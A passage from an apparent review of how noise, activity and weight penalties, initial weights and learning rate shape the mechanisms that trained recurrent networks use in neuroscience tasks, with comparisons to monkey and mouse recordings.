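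An irrelevant signal has no such benefit. It increases the activity penalty, and also the error if it overlaps with the relevant signal. In the linear model, the optimal code contains no irrelevant signal at any noise level. The width signal in the networks with low noise and a low penalty therefore probably remains from their random initial weights, because removing it would have reduced the loss very little.

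A control experiment supports this reading. When Stroud and colleagues set the initial input weights to zero, decoding of width stayed close to chance throughout training. When they made the initial input weights large, every stimulus was easy to decode throughout. They trained each network for only 1,000 steps, and longer training might remove more of the irrelevant signal. A researcher who found width in one of these networks could easily mistake a trace of the initial weights for a solution to the task.

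### Suppressing a signal below threshold

A network can get rid of width by weakening the input weights that carry it, but it can't do this with colour because it needs colour later. Stroud and colleagues looked for the mechanism in two-unit networks, where they could plot every possible state.

With medium noise and a medium penalty, both colours typically drove both units below zero. ReLU set the units' outputs to zero, so the colours caused no activity penalty and a classifier could not tell them apart. For example, if a unit receives −1 from one colour and −2 from the other, its output is 0 for both. If the shape then adds 2, the output becomes 1 for the first colour and 0 for the second, so colour affects the network's activity again.

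The 50-unit networks used a similar mechanism. At the lowest noise and penalty, the share of negative colour inputs was what random weights would give. It rose as either setting increased, and nearly all colour inputs were negative when both were at their highest. Across the grid, this share correlated with early colour decoding at −0.9. This is a change in the weights, so noisier activity alone cannot explain it.

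Two-unit networks with the activation function tanh(x) + 1 gave similar results. With this function, as with ReLU but not ordinary tanh, a unit's output and its response to small input changes can both be zero or close to it, so the result may not extend to ordinary tanh networks.

Sub-threshold suppression works in this task because the colour stays on the screen. While every unit is silent, the recurrent connections transmit nothing, and a unit's summed input follows only the external input and a constant bias. If the colour disappeared, its effect would decay with the 50-millisecond time constant, and less than 0.01% of it would remain after half a second.

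### Comparison with monkey recordings

Stroud and colleagues compared the networks with recordings of 376 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two macaques. The monkeys watched the same stimuli and received juice after the rewarded combinations, but did not have to respond. The recordings began in the first session, so the researchers could compare the first half of the sessions with the second.

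During learning, the combination of colour and shape became easier to decode, while early colour and width became harder. The networks with medium noise and a medium penalty showed all three changes. In networks with low noise and a low penalty, decoding hardly changed in these periods. In networks with high noise and a low penalty, early colour became easier to decode.

Firing rates in the monkeys also fell over learning. Late in learning, they were no higher in the colour period than before the colour appeared, but they rose when the shape appeared. Sub-threshold suppression predicts this pattern, although the evidence is indirect because the recordings contain only spikes.

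The match has other limits. Late in learning, a decoder for width trained on some stimulus combinations still worked well on others, so the monkeys' neurons kept a substantial width signal. The match also depended on the initial weights, since networks with zero or very large initial input weights did not show the monkeys' mixture of increases and decreases. The comparison makes some settings more plausible than others as a model of prefrontal cortex, but the task alone would not have been enough to identify them.

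### Holding one number over a delay

Once a stimulus has gone, a network has to keep some activity going to remember it. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, analysed how noise and penalties affect a very simple memory. A linear network receives a brief pulse of size z and has to output z after a delay τ, which they measure in time constants of a single unit. Its equations are

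dx/dt = −x + Wx + b u(t)

y = c·x

where u is the pulse and y is the output. The task does not constrain the output at any other time. Qian and Pehlevan fix the length of the readout vector c at 1, so the network cannot save activity by enlarging its readout weights.

The activity cost E_x is the total squared activity after a pulse of size 1, including any activity after the readout. The weight cost is the sum of the squared recurrent and input weights.

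If only the weight penalty matters, the best recurrent matrix is W = αccᵀ. This matrix has rank one, so the recurrent connections act along a single direction in the state space. For delays of at least one time constant, α approaches 1, and the memory becomes a single state that barely decays. Qian and Pehlevan prove that no stable linear network has a lower weight penalty.

Training can favour a rank-one memory even without a penalty. Qian and Pehlevan show that plain gradient descent from very small weights aligns the input, recurrent and readout weights along one direction. For delays longer than two time constants, the recurrent weights then become unstable unless the researcher caps them. So finding a rank-one memory in a trained network does not show that the task requires one.

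### A chain of units keeps activity low

A persistent state is active for the whole delay, although the task needs output only at the end. If only activity matters, the best strategy is to keep the signal very small until just before the readout and then amplify it sharply. Because the output must reach 1 and the readout vector has length 1, the activity must reach at least 1 at the readout, but the network can reduce how long it stays high.

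Qian and Pehlevan prove that the activity cost of any stable linear network with N units is at least τ/N. For given recurrent weights and the best input weights, the cost is 1/(cᵀMc), where M is a matrix that depends on the delay. Three facts lead to the bound:

1. The trace of M never increases as the delay gets longer.
2. Added up over all possible delays, the trace comes to exactly N. At a delay of τ, it can therefore be at most N/τ.
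3. Because c has length 1, cᵀMc cannot exceed the trace, so the cost cannot be less than τ/N.

With a delay of 10 time constants and 100 units, the bound is 0.1.

A long chain comes within a constant factor of this. Each unit decays at rate a and drives the next with strength k, and the last unit provides the output. If a = N/τ and k is much larger than a, the activity penalty approaches πτ/N, or about 0.31 in the same example. The penalty for a single persistent mode is at least eτ, or 27.2, and it reaches this minimum when α is 0.95.

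The chain needs very large weights to achieve this. With a = 10 and k = 100, its squared recurrent weights add up to almost a million, compared with 0.9 for the single mode. When both penalties apply, the best chain therefore has an intermediate length. Qian and Pehlevan estimate that this length grows in proportion to λ^(−1/4) τ^(3/4), where λ is now the strength of the weight penalty relative to the activity penalty. Dividing λ by 16 would double the length. They caution that the exponents probably depend on the assumption of a simple chain. Their numerically optimised networks also had chain-like connections, but with added feedback connections between the stages.

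Low activity does not imply a chain either, because a network with quite different dynamics can perform the same task with similarly low activity. Qian and Pehlevan also construct a network of oscillating units whose rhythms cancel for most of the delay and line up at the readout. By their formula, its activity cost in the same example would be about 0.23.

### Why the largest activity may not control the output

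A toy chain of three steps, each amplifying the signal ten times, shows how amplification changes the relation between activity and output. The last column shows how much the output would change per unit of extra activity at each step.

| | Activity at steps 1, 2, 3 | Output change per unit of extra activity |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifying chain | 0.01, 0.1, 1 | 100, 10, 1 |
| Steady memory | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

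In the amplifying chain, adding 0.01 at the first step doubles the output, while adding the same amount at the last step changes it by only 1%. But about 99% of the squared activity occurs at the last step, so a researcher who kept only the directions with the most variance would discard the first step as noise.

Qian and Pehlevan found that when activity was penalised heavily relative to weights, their optimised linear networks had high-rank recurrent weights, yet activity occupied only a few dimensions because the strongly amplified signal dominated the variance. The dimensionality of activity was therefore a poor guide to the complexity of the connections.

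The example also shows why robustness to noise conflicts with low activity. Random noise of size 0.01 at the first step of the amplifying chain is as large as the signal, and the chain amplifies both. In the steady memory, the same noise would change the output by 1%.

The general result follows from a simple conservation law. Let q be the list of output changes per unit of extra activity in each unit at a given moment. The product q·x, for a pulse of size 1, has to stay at 1 throughout the delay, because the activity at any moment has to produce the final output of 1. If activity is small, sensitivity must be large. Adding up over the delay, Qian and Pehlevan obtain

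E_x E_q ≥ τ²

where E_q is the total squared sensitivity. The variance that noise adds to the output is proportional to this quantity if one counts only the sensitivity during the delay.

| Network with 100 units and a delay of 10 | Activity cost E_x | Noise sensitivity E_q | Squared recurrent weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One persistent mode, α = 0.95 | 27.2 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Chain, a = 10 and k = 100 | about 0.3 | more than 10¹⁹⁵ | about 1,000,000 |

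Any linear network with an activity cost of 0.31 must have a noise sensitivity of at least 320, and the simple chain's is far higher. When Qian and Pehlevan added a penalty of strength γ on E_q and penalised weights very little, their optimised networks did better, coming close to the limit of τ². In that case the best activity cost is τ√γ, which is 1 for a delay of 10 and γ = 0.01.

With the noise penalty, activity stayed roughly constant during the delay instead of almost vanishing, and its dimensionality now rose with the rank of the recurrent weights. A researcher measuring only dimensionality could therefore find a simple memory or a complex one, depending on how much noise the network had to tolerate.

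The conflict depends on what the modeller holds fixed. This task requires the output to be the same size as the stimulus, so absolute noise matters. If only the ratio of signal to noise mattered, amplification could be useful because it would strengthen both signal and noise. Qian and Pehlevan also point out that the conflict is specific to recurrent networks. In linear feedforward networks, tolerance of additive noise generally goes together with small weights and small activity.

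### What carries over to nonlinear networks

The bounds apply only to linear networks. To test whether the trade-offs also hold in nonlinear networks, Qian and Pehlevan trained networks of 80 tanh units to remember one of two values and to hold the output for a short window after the delay. They used five random starting points for each balance between the weight and activity penalties.

When the penalty on weights was strong, the networks had low rank and stored the two values in separate stable fixed points. A strong penalty on activity removed those fixed points and produced high-rank networks that timed a burst of activity around the readout window. These networks were also more sensitive to noise. Sensitivity still fell roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of activity, although the exact law no longer held.

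Attractors are among the structures researchers most often attribute to memory tasks, but here the relative strength of the weight and activity penalties determined whether they formed. The short delay and single readout window make a burst of activity possible, but a task with unpredictable delays might rule it out.

A second set of simulations supports this. Qian and Pehlevan trained networks of 128 saturating, non-negative units to reproduce a one-dimensional choice signal recorded in the anterior lateral motor cortex of mice that had to remember a left or right cue until a go signal. The researchers varied the balance of penalties over seven values and the noise over three, with 20 networks for each combination. Only networks trained with noise kept the choice stable when the go signal came late or not at all.

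Networks trained with an intermediate balance of the penalties best predicted the choice signal after the go signal, a period mostly left out of training. As the penalty on activity increased, disturbances along low-variance directions flipped the choice more often, as earlier work on the motor cortex had suggested they might. The agreement is qualitative, and the training target already contained part of the recorded activity.

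### Noise that grows with activity

The noise so far has had the same strength in every unit, regardless of the unit's activity, but the variability of real neurons tends to grow with their firing rate. Qian and colleagues (not the Qian who worked with Pehlevan) compared constant and activity-dependent noise in the feedforward networks described earlier. They made the noise variance proportional to |h|^p, where h is a unit's activity. Setting p = 0 gives additive noise, p = 1 gives Poisson-like noise and p = 2 gives multiplicative noise.

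With one hidden layer, the noise adds on average

σ² Σⱼ vⱼ |hⱼ|^p

to the squared output error, where vⱼ is the sum of the squared outgoing weights of unit j. For p = 0, only the weights remain, which is why additive noise acts like an L2 penalty. For larger p, the error also depends on activity, and the earlier comparison between separate and mixed codes becomes relevant.

In the example with two independent variables on a square, both codes have outgoing squared weights of 1 per unit, but the mixed code needs a larger baseline to keep its units non-negative. The added error, in units of σ², is then:

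| Noise | Separate code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Poisson-like | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Multiplicative | 2.67 | 4.67 |

Additive noise favours neither code, while Poisson-like and multiplicative noise favour separation. This held in simulations, where networks that learned four unrelated functions separated their wiring into four modules under Poisson-like or multiplicative noise, but not under additive noise. More multiplicative noise made the modules clearer but increased the error on the task.

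Qian and colleagues summed the formula above over the layers to obtain the penalty described earlier, which needs no noise. It produced modules for both p = 1 and p = 2. An ordinary activity penalty could also produce modules, but it left some units permanently silent. The new penalty mostly avoided this because it has little effect on units with weak outgoing connections. Given enough training data, networks with the new penalty also tolerated multiplicative noise better than networks with an L2 penalty, though neither was trained with noise.

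The same reasoning applies to dropout, which resembles multiplicative noise because switching off a unit causes a disturbance proportional to its activity. Dropout also produced modules, but in Lange and colleagues' digit-recognition networks it mainly made units redundant. Similar noise can therefore separate a task's independent functions, or make units duplicate one another if the task has no such functions.

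These tests used only feedforward networks, including small linear ones with a single hidden layer. In a recurrent network, noise feeds back through the recurrent connections, so its effect on the output depends on the network's dynamics as well as on each unit's outgoing weights. Even additive noise would therefore not be equivalent to an L2 penalty. Whether Poisson-like noise creates modules in recurrent networks remains to be tested.

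### Using noise to obtain readable variables

Noise and penalties can also be used to make a network easier to interpret. Miller, Eckstein and colleagues used them this way in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs* (2023). They trained networks to predict the next choice of an animal or artificial agent, rather than to perform a task well, to discover which variables the animal or agent keeps track of.

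A disentangled recurrent network has five internal variables, each with its own small feedforward network that updates it. Every variable passes through a noisy channel from one step to the next, and so does every input to the update networks. A channel turns a value z into a random number with mean mz and standard deviation s, and training adjusts both m and s. The penalty on the channel at each step is

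½(m²z² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

which measures how far the channel's output is from pure noise with mean 0 and variance 1. With m = 0 and s = 1, the channel carries no information and the penalty is zero. Sending a value of 1 with m = 1 and s = 0.1 incurs a penalty of 2.3. The network therefore reduces the noise in a channel only if the information improves its predictions by enough. A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

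Miller and colleagues first tested the method on agents with known variables. The agents repeatedly chose between two options whose chances of reward drifted over time. One agent kept a running value for each option and updated only the one it had just chosen. After training on 1,000 sessions of 500 choices each, the network had two of its five channels between steps open. The variables in those two channels closely followed the agent's two values, and each changed only after the agent chose the matching option.

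The penalties on channels into the update networks help explain why the variables came out unmixed. A network could instead store the sum and the difference of the two values, which contain the same information. But after a left choice, the new difference depends on the old value of the left option, which must be computed from both the old sum and the old difference. The update would therefore need additional open channels, each with its own penalty. With separate values, each update needs only the choice and the reward.

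The method also recovered an agent with a different structure, in which one variable tracked average reward and influenced the updates of another variable that controlled choice. The researchers knew the true structure of both agents, so these are stronger tests of the method than a plausible-looking result on animal data.

Miller and colleagues then fitted networks to the choices of 20 rats. With β = 0.003, the networks predicted new sessions about as well as the best hand-built model, and with β = 0.001 they did slightly better. But the number of variables depended on β. For one example rat, the network used a single variable at β = 0.03, which mixed seeking reward with repeating earlier choices. At 0.01, it also used a slower variable for repetition alone, and at 0.003 a third, much slower one that changed how the other two updated.

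The rat's behaviour was the same in all three fits, so the number of variables in any one of them does not depend only on the rat. Predictions on held-out sessions can show that a model is too simple, but several models may predict almost equally well. Miller and colleagues recommend fitting several networks at each of several values of β and treating the resulting variables as hypotheses to test in new experiments.

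## How do rich and lazy learning, and other choices about training, change the result?

In the networks that Stroud and colleagues trained to combine colour and shape, the size of the initial input weights largely determined whether an irrelevant stimulus was still readable after training. Theorists explain such effects with two regimes. In rich learning, the internal representation changes substantially to fit the task. In lazy learning, the initial, mostly random representation barely changes, and small adjustments to the weights are enough to produce the right output.

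### Two weights and one target

A feedforward network with one hidden unit is enough to show both regimes. With an input weight w and a readout weight a, its output is a·w·x. If the correct output is x itself, training has to bring the product aw to 1. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with extremely small steps, changes the weights at the rates

da/ds = w(1 − aw), dw/ds = a(1 − aw)

where s is training time. It follows that a² and w² both change at the rate 2aw(1 − aw), so a² − w² keeps its initial value throughout training. This value and the condition aw = 1 fix the final weights.

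| | Start at a = 10, w = 0 | Start at a = w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| a² − w² throughout | 100 | 0 |
| Final weights | a ≈ 10.0005, w ≈ 0.1 | a = w = 1 |
| Training time until aw reaches 0.9 | 0.02 | 3.4 |

The network that starts at a = 10 is lazy. Its large readout weight multiplies any change in w by ten, so w hardly needs to move and the error falls quickly. In the network that starts at 0.1, each weight has to grow tenfold, and growth is slow at first because each weight's rate of change depends on the other weight. After training, the two networks give the same output for every input.

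The regime depends on the task as well as the starting point. If the target slope were 100 instead of 1, the network that starts at a = 10 and w = 0 would end near a = 12.7 and w = 7.9, which is far from lazy.

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, use the same conservation law in linear feedforward networks with many units. The conserved quantity is the matrix W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ, where W₁ holds the input weights and W₂ the readout weights. They find an exact solution for the training process when this matrix is a multiple of the identity, and show that the relative size of the two layers matters as well as the overall size of the weights.

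Large initial weights do not guarantee lazy learning. A single unit with a = w = 10 starts with an output 100 times too large, and both weights have to shrink to 1. Adding a second unit with a = −10 and w = 10 cancels the first unit's output. Training then only has to change the size of one unit's weights from 10 to 10.025 and the other's from 10 to 9.975. Similarly, in a wide network with large random weights, many contributions nearly cancel, and small changes to all of them add up to the required output.

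### Measuring how much a network has changed

Liu, Baratin and colleagues (2024), in *How connectivity structure shapes rich and lazy learning in neural circuits*, use three measures. (This is a different Liu from the one who placed units on a grid.)

1. The weight change is the square root of the summed squared changes of all weights. In the example above, it is 0.1 for the lazy network and 1.27 for the rich one.
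2. Representation alignment compares the network's activity before and after training. For every pair of inputs, the researchers take the dot product of the two activity patterns at the last time step, which gives a matrix R₀ before training and R₁ after it. The alignment is Tr(R₁R₀)/(‖R₁‖‖R₀‖), where ‖R‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It equals 1 if the pattern of similarities has not changed. If two inputs start with perpendicular activity patterns of equal length and end with identical ones, it is 0.71.
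3. Tangent kernel alignment makes the same comparison for another matrix, the neural tangent kernel. Its entry for two inputs is the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights, and it measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for the other. If the kernel stays constant, the network learns like a linear model with fixed features.

For the network with two weights, the tangent kernel is (a² + w²)xx′. The factor a² + w² goes from 100 to 100.02 in lazy learning and from 0.02 to 2 in rich learning. The alignment is 1 in both cases because it does not depend on the kernel's overall size, which is all that can change in this network. The measures can therefore give different results, and a study that reports only one may miss a large change. They also depend on network width, which Liu and colleagues held constant in their comparisons.

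### Building a slow mode or mixing existing ones

In a recurrent network, the initial weights determine which timescales are available before training. Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, worked out what follows from this for a simple memory. Leaving out scale factors, their network is

dh/dt = −h + Wh + u x(t)

y = v·h

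where h is the activity, x(t) is random input, u holds the input weights and v the readout weights. The output should be a running sum of past inputs in which an input from t time units ago counts with weight e^(−ct). The required memory therefore has a time constant of 1/c, measured in time constants of a single unit.

Activity along an eigenvector of W with eigenvalue λ decays at the rate 1 − λ, so a slow memory needs an eigenvalue close to 1. The eigenvalues of a large random matrix fill a disc around zero. The size of the initial weights sets the disc's radius σ, which has to be below 1 for the network to be stable.

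When σ is small, learning is rich and proceeds as follows:

1. The vectors u and v each grow in the direction of the other, until both point along the average of their starting directions. The time this takes is proportional to −ln σ.
2. The recurrent weights grow along the same direction, and one eigenvalue leaves the disc.
3. This eigenvalue moves to 1 − c, where it gives exactly the required memory.

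After the vectors have aligned, the network's response to a brief input is pe^(−gt), where p depends on the input and readout weights and g on the recurrent weights. The loss is then

L = p²/(2g) − 2p/(g + c) + 1/(2c)

which is zero only at p = 1 and g = c. With c = 0.2, a network without output has a loss of 2.5. If it adjusted p but formed no slow mode, so that g stayed at 1, the lowest loss it could reach would be 1.11. The squared lengths of u and v change at equal rates, as a² and w² do in the two-weight network.

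The slow mode can appear very late in training. In a simplified version with p fixed at 1 and c close to zero, Bordelon and colleagues find that g³ falls at a constant rate. If g starts at 1, the network's time constant has only doubled after 87.5% of the required training time, and it reaches 10 after 99.9%. A researcher who stopped training on the plateau would see almost no sign of the slow mode.

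When σ is large enough, a network can keep its initial recurrent weights almost unchanged and mix the timescales it already has. For very large networks, Bordelon and colleagues prove that this works if and only if c lies between 1 − σ and 1 + σ. The longest memory that a network can learn lazily is therefore 1/(1 − σ):

| Radius σ of the initial eigenvalues | Longest time constant that lazy learning can reach |
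|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.98 | 50 |

In their simulation with σ = 0.98 and c = 0.3, the eigenvalues did not visibly move during training. In networks of 250 units, the recurrent weights changed more as the required memory crossed the threshold. They attribute the gradual transition to the limited network size and training time.

For c = 0.3, a network that starts at σ = 0.2 must build a single slow mode with eigenvalue 0.7, while one that starts at σ = 0.98 can perform the task without that mode. The second network also has slow modes, but they existed before training, and some are far slower than the task requires. Comparing the eigenvalues before and after training would keep a researcher from attributing those modes to the memory task.

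The task also permits other solutions. Bordelon and colleagues construct feedforward chains of units that approximate the same memory, with an error that falls exponentially as the chain gets longer. They conclude that the task, gradient descent and the initial weights together produce low-dimensional dynamics.

Some tasks cannot be learned lazily. If the memory has to oscillate with angular frequency ω as it decays, the condition for lazy learning becomes √((1 − c)² + ω²) < σ. For c = 0.1 and ω = 1, the left side is 1.35, so no stable initial network could learn the task lazily. In the rich regime, a pair of eigenvalues moved to the required values, but their path depended on σ. With σ = 0.05, they emerged one after the other along the negative real axis, collided, and then became a complex-conjugate pair, which produces the oscillation.

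These results are for linear networks with purely random input. In nonlinear networks trained on standard neuroscience tasks, lazy solutions may not be stable.

### Large readout weights and oblique dynamics

Large readout weights tend to make feedforward networks lazy. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, found a different effect in recurrent ones. They write the output as

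z = ρ ‖w‖ ‖x‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the readout vector, ‖x‖ is the length of the activity vector, and ρ is the correlation between their directions. Activity cannot be very small in a network that has to sustain stable dynamics. With activity of length 10 and a required output of 1, a readout vector of length 0.2 needs a correlation of 0.5, while a readout vector of length 20 needs only 0.005.

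Small readout weights therefore lead to aligned dynamics, in which the largest patterns of activity produce the output. Large readout weights lead to oblique dynamics, in which the largest patterns are almost perpendicular to the readout and small components of activity produce the output.

Schuessler and colleagues confirmed this in five neuroscience tasks, training all weights with Adam and adding noise to the activity. Training increased the small readout weights somewhat, but a large gap between the two groups remained. In one task, the network had to produce a clockwise or anticlockwise rotation on two outputs, depending on a brief cue:

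| Rotation task, one network of each kind | Small readout weights | Large readout weights |
|---|---|---|
| Output variance explained by the two largest components of activity | 99% | 0.5% |
| Components needed to explain 90% of activity | 4 | 5 |
| Main activity in the two conditions | rotates in opposite directions | rotates in the same direction |

The oblique network needed eight components to reconstruct its output well, although its activity had barely more dimensions than the aligned network's. Plotting only the two largest components would therefore have hidden the opposite rotations that the task requires. Schuessler and colleagues note that the default initial weights in standard software produce large readout weights. A researcher who keeps these defaults will usually be studying oblique networks, or unstable ones if they were trained without noise.

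The link to lazy learning lies in the order in which solutions appear during training. With large readout weights, a recurrent network first finds a solution that is sensitive to noise, and training then slowly replaces it with oblique dynamics. In this slower phase, the network develops negative feedback that suppresses fluctuations along the readout direction, where the large weights would amplify them. Pushing an oblique network's activity along the readout direction caused a large but brief error, whereas pushing it along the largest components caused a lasting shift in the timing of the rotation. In aligned networks, both kinds of push had lasting effects.

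Large readout weights also leave the internal dynamics freer to vary, so oblique networks differed more from one another than aligned ones did. The differences between the regimes were smaller when the initial recurrent weights were small enough for activity to die away. Researchers therefore have to report the readout and recurrent scales together.

Recordings from monkey motor cortex show a similar ordering but a smaller contrast. When monkeys turned a pedal, the correlation between neural activity and the fitted readout of hand velocity was 0.04 to 0.07. In experiments where monkeys moved a cursor through a brain–computer interface, it was 0.17 to 0.23. The experimenters had usually chosen the interface's readout to lie along the largest components of activity, so this choice accounts for some of the correlation.

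### The structure of the initial connections

Two sets of initial weights can have the same overall size but different structure. Liu and colleagues varied the rank of the initial recurrent weights by keeping only the strongest directions of a random Gaussian matrix and rescaling the result to the original size. They trained ReLU networks on three decision and memory tasks, including context-dependent decision-making, and on recognising handwritten digits presented as a sequence. They ran each setting ten times, and training reached similar losses throughout.

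Networks with low initial rank learned more richly by all three measures. The explanation is that a random low-rank matrix probably misses the directions the task needs. In 100 dimensions, for instance, the typical cosine between two random directions is only about 0.1. A high-rank matrix already covers most directions, so training has to change it less. The proof of this explanation covers only two-layer linear feedforward networks.

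Learning can still be lazy when the initial weights are low-rank, if they already align with the task's dominant features. When Liu and colleagues aligned the weights this way, the representation and the tangent kernel changed much less during training. The regime therefore depends on how the initial weights relate to the task as well as on their rank.

They also tested initial connections based on biology: wiring reconstructed from electron microscopy, connections with different statistics for different cell types, Dale's law, and an excess of chains in which one cell connects to another through a third. All had a lower effective rank than random Gaussian weights and led to richer learning. Adding Dale's law to make a network more realistic may therefore also change the learning regime. If the resulting network has a different structure, the cause could be the sign constraint itself or the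 larger changes made during training.

### More than one kind of rich learning

*A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (Bauer, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) shows that a recurrent network can change in different ways within the rich regime. The paper compares recurrent networks with deep feedforward ones. A recurrent network unrolled in time looks like a deep network with one layer per time step, except that it uses the same weights at every step instead of separate weights for each layer.

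The theory describes very wide networks after long training with weight decay and noisy weight updates. It assumes small readout weights, which scale as 1/N with the number of units N, instead of the more usual 1/√N. With 256 units, the readout vector has a length of about 1 under the usual scaling and about 1/16 under the smaller one. This difference grows with N, so the choice of scaling matters more in larger networks.

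Bauer and colleagues first consider tasks with an input only at the start and a target only at the end. The strength of the learning signal is

λ = y²/(v w^(T−2) u)

where y is the size of the target, T is the number of steps, and v, w and u set the scale of the readout, recurrent and input weights. Below a critical strength, recurrent and deep networks develop the same representations, although these already differ from the untrained ones. Above it, the states of the recurrent network at different time steps become correlated, and one eigenvalue of the recurrent weights moves away from the rest. The deep network shows no such change.

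They demonstrate this with linear networks that sort four perpendicular inputs into two classes over eight steps. At that length, halving w multiplies λ by 2⁶ = 64. In this theory, doubling the weight decay on the recurrent connections halves w, so a modest change in regularisation could have a large effect on the representation. The result also adds to the account of slow modes by showing that an isolated eigenvalue can appear without any target at intermediate times, because the network reuses its weights and the learning signal is strong.

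Bauer and colleagues report that, in tasks with targets at several time steps, shared weights help recurrent networks fill in the steps without targets, whereas deep networks tend towards an average value at those steps. Some apparently smooth dynamics between target times could therefore come from the architecture.

Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, argue more generally that the division into two regimes is too coarse. They treat the activity patterns for each category as a cloud of points and ask how many dimensions a linear classifier needs to separate the clouds. Their measure, manifold capacity, is higher when it needs fewer. It is approximately

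(1 + 1/R²)/D

where R is the effective radius of the clouds relative to the distance of their centres from the origin, and D is their effective dimension. With R = 1 and D = 10, the capacity is 0.2. Training could raise it to 0.5 by halving the radius or by reducing the dimension to 4. Both would count as rich learning, but they produce different geometry.

Their main tests use feedforward networks, including large image classifiers, whose geometry passed through several distinct stages during training. Evidence from recurrent networks supports the same criticism. For example, oblique networks go through a long, non-lazy reorganisation, but the resulting dynamics look quite different from the aligned dynamics that small readout weights produce.

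### Selective units, dimensions and clusters

The clearest evidence of how the regimes affect representations comes from feedforward networks. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2022) describes a network that has to respond when exactly one of two inputs is on. After rich learning, the hidden units' input weights point towards the four possible combinations of inputs, whereas after lazy learning they point in arbitrary directions. The lazy network's hidden layer therefore randomly expands the input into more dimensions.

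Rich and lazy networks also differ in how they represent context-dependent decisions. In a simplified version of an experiment with people, feedforward networks saw blobs at positions on a five-by-five grid and had to report the horizontal position in one context and the vertical position in the other. Lazy networks preserved the whole grid in their hidden layer. Rich networks compressed the irrelevant direction in each context and placed the two relevant directions on perpendicular planes. In brain scans of people doing the original task, activity in parts of parietal and prefrontal cortex resembled that of the rich networks.

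*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), another feedforward study, shows that the regimes can also differ in behaviour. It trained networks to judge whether two symbols were the same. Rich networks developed hidden units whose weights for the two symbols pointed in the same or opposite directions, and after enough training symbols they reached the best possible accuracy on new ones. Lazy networks formed no such structure and relied on statistical differences between same and different pairs, which took much more training data.

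In recurrent networks, the evidence is more about dimensionality than single units. The linear theory predicts one slow mode in the rich regime and a mixture of many existing modes in the lazy one. The networks of Stroud and colleagues also fit the feedforward pattern. The task also affects the result. Flesch and colleagues discuss a comparison of recurrent networks in which tasks with flexible input-output mappings, such as context-dependent decisions, led to structured representations, while simpler tasks left the representations random.

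Rich learning does not necessarily make units selective. In the linear networks of Bordelon and colleagues, the slow mode lies along the average of two random vectors, so nearly every unit contributes to it. Because linear networks have rotational symmetry, rich learning can reduce the number of dimensions without making individual units specialise. Representation alignment is also unaffected by rotations, so a low value shows that the geometry changed but not that units specialised.

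For the same reason, mixed selectivity is weak evidence of lazy learning in the brain. Flesch and colleagues cite prefrontal neurons that combine several variables as consistent with the lazy regime, along with a recording in which the dimensionality of activity was close to its maximum. The high dimensionality is better evidence, because a rich network with few dimensions could also have units with mixed selectivity. They also cite the opposite pattern in monkeys that sorted images of animals by two schemes, where 29% of prefrontal neurons were active under only one scheme and 2% under both.

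The review *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about context-dependent decisions. The computation requires particular correlations between input and output weights, which divide the units into populations. The details of training determine whether those populations also appear as separate groups in the units' selectivity. According to the review, lazy learning changes only the readout weights, while rich learning can produce populations with pure selectivity.

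It is less clear whether richer learning produces more functional clusters in recurrent networks, because the 20-task experiment did not test a range of initial weight scales. Training softplus and tanh networks on those tasks with several readout scales would show whether the regime changes the number of clusters, and whether tanh networks form few clusters even when they learn richly.

### Learning rate, delay and the end of the trial

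The learning rate can also determine which mechanism a network uses. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which the network starts in a given state, keeps its output at 0 during a delay, and then switches it to 1. A constant pattern of activity cannot solve this task, because the activity has to differ between the delay and the response. The networks had 100 tanh units and recurrent weights of rank two, so their dynamics could be plotted in a plane.

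The networks developed two mechanisms for activating units one after another during the trial. In one, the state drifts through a row of slow points, where it moves very slowly without stopping, before settling at a fixed point. In the other, it travels round a limit cycle, a closed loop that attracts nearby states. After the trial, networks with slow points settled into persistent activity, while those with limit cycles repeated the sequence. An experimenter who recorded only during the trial could easily confuse the two mechanisms.

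With a delay of 75 milliseconds, low learning rates produced slow points and higher ones produced limit cycles. The reason is easiest to see in a one-variable model of a slow point that Kurtkaya and colleagues analyse:

dx/dt = x² + r

For small positive r, the state takes T = π/√r to pass through. A delay of 10 requires r = 0.099, and a delay of 20 requires r = 0.025. A change of 0.001 in r shifts the shorter delay by about 0.05 and the longer one by about 0.4, so doubling the delay makes it eight times as sensitive. A training step that is harmless for a short delay can therefore overshoot badly for a long one. In their analysis, the highest usable learning rate for slow points falls as T^(−β), with β between 4 and 5, so doubling the delay reduces that rate by a factor of 16 to 32.

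The mechanism a network appears to use for a task also depends on when training stops. With a delay of 150 milliseconds, one network first reduced its loss with a line of slow points. As training continued, the line bent into a curve and finally became a limit cycle.

A small change to the trial had a similar effect. Without a period after the response, networks usually formed stable fixed points. When Kurtkaya and colleagues added a post-response period of only 30 milliseconds, most networks formed limit cycles. This makes sense if the output has to switch off again, because a network whose state comes to rest while the output is on cannot switch it off. The two networks they show in detail had trained for different lengths of time, but a comparison of many networks after 500,000 passes confirmed the effect. It also showed that longer delays favour limit cycles.

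Knowing whether activity is persistent or sequential is therefore not enough to identify a memory mechanism. Sequences can come from slow points or limit cycles, and a network that produces a sequence during the trial may show persistent activity afterwards. Running a trained network past the end of the trial is an easy way to distinguish slow points from limit cycles. Kurtkaya and colleagues point out that this test may fail in a brain, because connections can change between the start and end of a trial.

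## Did grid cells in trained navigation networks come from the task or from the settings?

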